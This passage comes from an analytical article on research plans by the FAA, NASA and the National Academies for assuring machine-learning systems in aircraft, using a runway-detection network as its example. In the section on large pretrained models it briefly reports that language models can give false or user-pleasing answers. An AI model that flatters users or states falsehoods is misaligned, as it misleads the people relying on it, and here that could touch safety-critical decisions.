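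The FAA also planned to study three typical uses of AI, again without giving dates. In the first, a network replaces equations that take too long to solve in flight, as in the cruise-level adviser. The other two, recognising features in an image and interpreting the aircraft's surroundings, are harder, and the runway network belongs with them. The FAA proposed an industry standard for validating algorithms without looking at their internal workings, but left the standards bodies to decide which of them would write it.

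### NASA's longer view

NASA published its own research roadmap 18 months before the FAA's. To help prepare it, NASA held a meeting with Boeing in California in May 2022 that was open to industry, universities and government, according to Boeing and NASA's *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop* (2022). Cofer reports that the roadmap came out in January 2023 and divides research needs into short, medium and long term.

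*Autonomy Verification & Validation Roadmap and Vision 2045* examines how to verify autonomous aircraft for advanced air mobility, the industry's name for air taxis and similar services. It was written by a team from NASA, Boeing, Collins, General Electric and three universities, and is summarised by one of the groups involved, the Center for Autonomy at the University of Texas at Austin. The roadmap identifies algorithms that learn from data as particularly difficult to verify, and raises the safety and regulatory problems of having autonomous systems work alongside people.

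This appears to be the plan the FAA cited when its advisers first asked for a machine learning roadmap. The advisers objected that autonomy is a different subject, and their objection still holds.

Neogi's more recent list of NASA's open questions, from 2024, includes how to set limits on the behaviour of AI over its whole life, how far simulation can speed up AI development, and how to design systems that operate for long periods without a person watching. NASA researchers returned to these problems later that year in *Challenges and proposed solutions to development and assurance of autonomy in aviation* (Agogino, 2024).

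### The National Academies' ten research gaps

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) has the most detailed research agenda and identifies ten gaps. Its committee studied cars, medical robots and the power grid as well as aircraft regulation, and assessed the field as it stood at the end of 2024. The charity Open Philanthropy funded the study.

The table applies each gap to the runway network and gives the closest item in the FAA's plan.

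| Research gap | What it would mean for the runway network | Closest FAA item |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for specifying and collecting data | A written specification of the airports, weather and light that the images must cover | System testing |
| Benchmark data sets | A common set of approaches on which to compare networks | None |
| Learning methods for changing conditions | A network that stays accurate when snow becomes more frequent | Training methods |
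| Detecting false associations | A check that the network does not locate the runway by a nearby hangar | Aberrant behaviour |
| Explanations that scale | A practical way to trace a wrong answer to particular training images | Explainability, without a date |
| Representing complex uncertainty | One estimate of how wrong all four corners could be together | None |
| Calibrating complex uncertainty | Proof that the estimate is right as often as it should be | None |
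| Verifying larger networks | Proofs for networks with millions of weights | Numerical methods |
| Evaluating whole systems throughout their life | Tests of the network, monitor and aircraft together, repeated after updates | System testing |
| Measures for particular scenarios | A separate error limit for landing on snow | System testing |

All three plans call for new ways to verify systems that learn from data, and for specialists from different fields or organisations to work together. NASA's plan is the most long-term, and only the FAA's includes dates for policy papers. The National Academies committee covers machine learning itself in more depth than the FAA does, especially how a network should express uncertainty.

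A network that outputs four runway corners produces eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position for each corner. If it mistakes a taxiway for the runway, all four corners will be wrong in the same direction. Eight separate error estimates would not reveal this, because each covers only one number. The National Academies committee describes a practical alternative, which is to model the eight errors with a joint normal distribution, but warns that this is often a poor fit.

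Conformal prediction is another approach the committee mentions. In a simple version, engineers measure a network's errors on 1,000 images held back from training and sort them from smallest to largest. If the 990th error is 14 pixels, they can claim that about 99% of new errors will be no larger than 14 pixels. They don't have to assume anything about the shape of the error distribution, but the new images must come from the same conditions as the old ones. In Daedalean's project, the network's uncertainty estimates failed on runways absent from training, and images of those runways would not meet this requirement either.

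Even a well-calibrated network would need safeguards elsewhere in the aircraft. The National Academies committee compares an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a common safety target of one error in a billion. The comparison is rough because the classifier's errors are measured per image and aviation limits are set per flight hour, but the difference is too large for the units to matter much. The committee concludes that current machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to design systems that are safer than their machine-learning components.

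### A shared catalogue of failures

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge in assuring AI, and it wanted research on aberrant behaviour to continue so that designers could allow for it in their own systems. However, its timetable has only one entry for this research, the list due at the end of 2025, which would soon be out of date if it were not updated.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a model for a more lasting record of failures in learned systems. Pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses to it in confidence, and researchers can search the reports. A similar catalogue for learned systems would record each failure, the input that caused it, how it was found, whether retraining removed it, and the network's design. Entries could come from published studies, flight tests and manufacturers. The catalogue could start with failures that are already known,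 including the river with two bridges that Daedalean's system tracked, the F-15 networks that caused a roll oscillation, and the collision-avoidance network that sometimes failed to turn away from an intruder.

The catalogue would be most useful if it could show how many types of failure remain undiscovered, since nobody has been able to show that a list of a network's failure conditions is complete. Biologists face the same problem when they count animals they cannot all see, and they solve it by counting twice. Two teams would look for failures in the same network without consulting each other. If the first finds A types, the second finds B, and C types appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

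N = A × B / C

Suppose one team finds 40 types and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 50, and the teams have found 46 between them, so about 4 are missing. If only 6 were in common, the estimate would be 200, and the 64 types found would be less than a third of the total.

The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which makes C too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The study would succeed if its estimate from early searches roughly matched the number of failure types found later in testing and service. An applicant could then use a measurement, as well as a reviewer's opinion, to support the claim that a list of failures is nearly complete.

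### Failure rates in service

Nobody has published how often an approved learned system fails in airline service. The FAA expects manufacturers to monitor such systems under its existing programme for continued operational safety, and notes that data from service can reveal faults quickly. But its research plan includes no study of whether evidence gathered before approval predicts failures in service.

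Such a study could start in shadow mode, in which the network runs on a normal flight but the aircraft ignores its output. After landing, engineers compare the runway positions the network calculated with satellite navigation and survey data. They would need to record the software version, the weather, the number of approaches and every error above a stated size.

A fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 1.5 million flight hours a year. By the 3/p rule, about ten weeks without a failure would be enough to support the failure rate permitted for major conditions. Supporting the rate permitted for hazardous conditions would take 20 years, and each new version of the software would restart the count. Fleet data could therefore show whether level C systems meet their permitted failure rate, but not whether level A systems do.

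Success would mean that the developer's prediction was right. If tests before approval suggest two errors per 1,000 approaches, engineers should see about 10 in 5,000. If errors occur independently, anything from 4 to 17 would be consistent with the prediction, while 30 would show that the test data had missed something about real operations. Repeating this for several networks would show which kinds of test evidence engineers can trust.

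Investigators also need to know what the network received when it failed. Neogi asks what minimum information is needed to reconstruct an accident involving machine learning, and how to compress it. At one byte per pixel, the cropped runway images that Daedalean's second network received would take about 9 megabytes for a 90-second approach, which is easy to store. But a recorder would need the full images too, because the cropped ones would not show why the first network chose that part of the picture.

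The National Academies committee wants an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses, and wants manufacturers to correct the known causes in systems already in use. Shadow mode would help because it finds near misses that no pilot notices. An approach on which the network picked the wrong runway would count as a near miss even though the aircraft landed normally.

### Public data for comparing networks

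The National Academies committee credits the public image collection ImageNet with driving much of the progress in computer vision, and finds that few comparable data sets exist for safety-critical systems. It wants each new set to divide the task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure would cause in each. For scenario i, let p be its share of operations, f the network's failure rate and h the harm. The risk is:

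R = p₁f₁h₁ + p₂f₂h₂ + …

The network should keep R below a limit for every plausible mix of scenarios, not just for the mix in the training data. Suppose network A fails on 1 in 10,000 landings on clear runways and 1 in 100 on snow. Network B fails on 5 in 10,000 in both. If every failure does equal harm, the results depend on where the aircraft flies:

| Landings on snow | Failures of A per 10,000 landings | Failures of B per 10,000 landings |
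|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.2 | 5 |
| 20% | 21 | 5 |

Network A is more accurate on average at mostly snow-free airports, but an airline in northern Norway should choose network B. The committee notes that designing for the worst mix of conditions can make a system too conservative, since B is four times worse than A almost everywhere else. It suggests research on networks that adapt to the conditions or switch between models, although changing behaviour in service would create new assurance problems.

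For the runway network, a public benchmark would need video of approaches, the aircraft's measured position, and surveyed runway positions. The organisers would keep some airports secret so that developers could not train on them. If a network had no failures on 60 secret runways, the organisers could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 20 runways of the same kind. That is far from an approval standard, but it would be much better evidence than the 14 airports in Daedalean's whole data set, and every developer would face the same test.

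Cofer suggests measuring the coverage of such data by scenarios instead of pixels. Engineers would describe each scene in a scripting language, for example two parallel runways in rain with the sun behind them, and software would generate labelled images from the description. A reviewer could then check which scenes were missing. The benchmark would still need real photographs, because networks that do well on synthetic images can do badly on real ones. Its organisers could test the benchmark by flying several of the networks and checking whether those that ranked highest also made the fewest errors in the air.

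### Repeating the studies

The FAA's timetable does not include repeating earlier research, even though many results in this field come from one team working on one network. Neogi lists reproducibility among NASA's guiding principles for AI and says that different assurance methods should not give contradictory results. Findings on the collision-avoidance networks seem to conflict, since Bak and Tran found collisions while another study found none.

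General Electric's level A runway study would be a good one to repeat because its network is open-source and its images came from a simulator. A second team could do this in stages:

1. It runs the original tests again, using the same network and images. This would reveal mistakes in the calculations.
2. It trains new versions on the same images, from different random starting weights. This would show whether the first result was lucky.
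3. It collects images of other runways, including real ones. This would show how much the result depended on a single simulated runway.

The original network's average error at night was 15.7. If ten retrained versions gave errors between 14 and 17, an applicant could treat that figure as a property of the method, but if the errors ranged from 8 to 40, the figure would apply only to the original network. The second team should also write its own list of failure conditions before reading the first team's, so that the catalogue has the two independent lists it needs.

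A failed replication would also be useful, especially if the FAA could identify the stage at which the results diverged. For that, the original team would have to release its data, settings and failed attempts. Companies may refuse, but the FAA could require the release in research it funds.

### How much pilots rely on a network

The first learned systems will mostly advise pilots, and their low assurance levels depend partly on pilots rejecting bad advice. The FAA treats how pilots respond to the advice as a question of human factors, not AI, unless AI introduces risks that other automation does not. It points out that the industry has long experience designing automation that pilots can understand.

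The FAA's advisers on human factors think AI may differ from traditional automation. In October 2024 the REDAC subcommittee noted that AI can generate new solutions to problems and might one day reason or negotiate with pilots. The FAA had written in its roadmap that pilots cannot reason or negotiate with a system containing AI. The subcommittee asked the FAA to examine the main differences between AI and traditional automation. It also proposed that crews manage AI as one of their resources under crew resource management, whereas the roadmap states that AI cannot be part of it.

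The FAA had said it would avoid "human-centric language" about AI. The subcommittee also warned that people who know little about human factors might take this as a rejection of human-centred design, which means designing equipment around its users' needs. The subcommittee recommended human-centred design for AI.

In its published reply, the FAA reprinted these comments but answered only the subcommittee's formal recommendations. One was to give high priority to research on new cockpit alerting systems, which the subcommittee expects AI to make more complex. The FAA agreed that the research was a priority, but the project's funding had not yet been confirmed. None of this is a study of how often pilots accept a network's mistakes.

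A simulator experiment could test whether pilots notice when the runway network gives wrong guidance, but the errors would have to be rare. Pilots who see a mistake on every fifth approach will check every answer, whereas they may stop checking after 500 correct answers in a row. Each pilot would therefore fly a long series of approaches with correct guidance, then one with an unexpected error, such as guidance towards a parallel taxiway. Each pilot would provide only one useful result, because a second error would not be a surprise.

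Sixty pilots would be enough to detect a serious problem. If all 60 rejected the wrong guidance in time, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 20 similar pilots would miss the error. If 12 missed it, the rate would be around 20%, and a safety assessment that assumed pilots catch nearly every error would be wrong. A second group would receive the same guidance from a system described as conventional, to test whether pilots trust AI differently. The researchers would also have to count how often pilots rejected correct guidance, since a pilot who ignores the network gets no benefit from it.

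Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the experiment would probably underestimate how many errors they miss in service. The experiment would succeed if it produced a measured figure that safety engineers could use in place of an assumption, with the direction of its bias stated.

### Reinforcement learning

The FAA does not mention reinforcement learning in its roadmap, although the networks that flew the X-62A and Boeing's collision-avoidance network both learned this way. If engineers freeze such a network before flight, it counts as learned AI. But its training data are the situations it happened to enter while it practised, with no labelled examples, so an applicant cannot show that the data are accurate and representative in the usual sense.

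The National Academies committee lists reinforcement learning as one of five kinds of component that need benchmark data. It describes collecting the data in two phases. People first operate the system to provide good examples, and early controllers then add variety. Collecting the data safely may require special test ranges or very accurate simulators.

Cofer's team suspected that Boeing's network failed in certain situations because the simulator had rarely produced them. Researchers could test this by training 20 collision-avoidance networks with different starting weights and rewards, recording how often each one visited every region of distance, direction and speed, and then using a solver to find its failures. If the failures were concentrated in the rarely visited regions, engineers could use a map of the visits to decide where to look for failures in the next network.

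Researchers would test the map by using it to predict the most dangerous regions of a new network before running the solver on it. If the tenth of the space they named contained 80% of the failures, testing could concentrate there. If it contained about 10%, the map would be no better than chance, and the failures would probably be caused by the rewards instead. For example, a developer who rewards a network only for keeping its distance may get one that turns more sharply than passengers or the airframe can stand, however thoroughly it was trained.

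### Large pretrained models

Developers often take a model that someone else has pretrained on a huge collection of data and adjust it for their own task with a smaller set. The FAA's plans for such models deal mainly with large language models used on the ground. The FAA thinks these could write software tests, trace requirements and eventually review an applicant's safety reports, but warns that they can invent material. Its plans do not include research on pretrained models built into the aircraft.

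Another REDAC subcommittee objected to leaving out generative AI, mainly because it could make air traffic operations more efficient. The subcommittee accepted that the FAA should begin with systems that always give the same output for the same input. The FAA agreed with the recommendation and said it was creating a chief AI officer post, but the research it described was in parts of air traffic management that are not safety-critical.

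The National Academies committee concluded that large pretrained models fell short of safety standards. Language models can produce false statements or answers that merely please the user, and people can deliberately manipulate them. Their size also makes it virtually impossible to trace an answer to its cause. The committee did see a use for them in translating written requirements into formal specifications. Its assessment dates from the end of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but better performance does not make their answers easier to trace.

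A pretrained image model might help the runway network recognise snow and glare better because it was trained on millions of photographs of other things. The committee asks how far such training reduces the risk from unfamiliar objects, and leaves the answer to research. But the applicant may not know what those photographs contained, and could not then show that the data were relevant or correctly labelled.

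A study could compare two sets of runway networks of the same size, one set pretrained and the other trained only on runway images. It would test both on airports new to both, and count large errors separately from the average. It should also measure how often networks fail together. Suppose two networks each fail on 1% of images. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01%. If they shared a pretrained model and both failed on 0.3%, the second network would provide much less protection than a designer assuming independence would expect. This matters for the proposal to reach level C by pairing two dissimilar networks, because two suppliers could unknowingly start from the same model.

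### Whether industry will supply the evidence sooner

The FAA has good reasons to wait for industry. Companies have the aircraft, the data and a commercial reason to hurry, while the FAA took 21 months just to publish its contract study. The FAA also believes that real projects keep its criteria realistic. It plans to time its guidance to the pace of industry experience and standards, and to focus public research on AI-specific questions that it can answer in time to be useful.

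Cofer's advice to start with simple networks supports this view. Neogi of NASA likewise recommends starting with functions that have clear requirements, outputs that someone can check, and a way to correct mistakes. She warns that deploying or standardising machine learning too early could set back the whole industry, which is a reason to gain experience first.

Industry will probably supply some of the missing evidence, especially failure rates in service, which only operators can collect. The FAA is also well placed to obtain this evidence. The National Academies committee observes that the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US car safety regulator tends to get involved near the end. The FAA could therefore use each issue paper to ask for data on hours flown, software versions and errors, and then publish the combined figures without naming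 the companies.

Companies will start with projects they expect to succeed. Approving ten AI systems that recommend cruise levels would not show how well AI recognizes snow-covered runways. Companies are also least likely to publish abandoned projects, which might contain the most useful failures. They have little incentive to fund public benchmarks or repeat studies, which help competitors as much as the company that pays. The incentive is weakest for research on pilots, because if a company found that pilots missed one in five of its system's runway errors, its product would be harder to approve.
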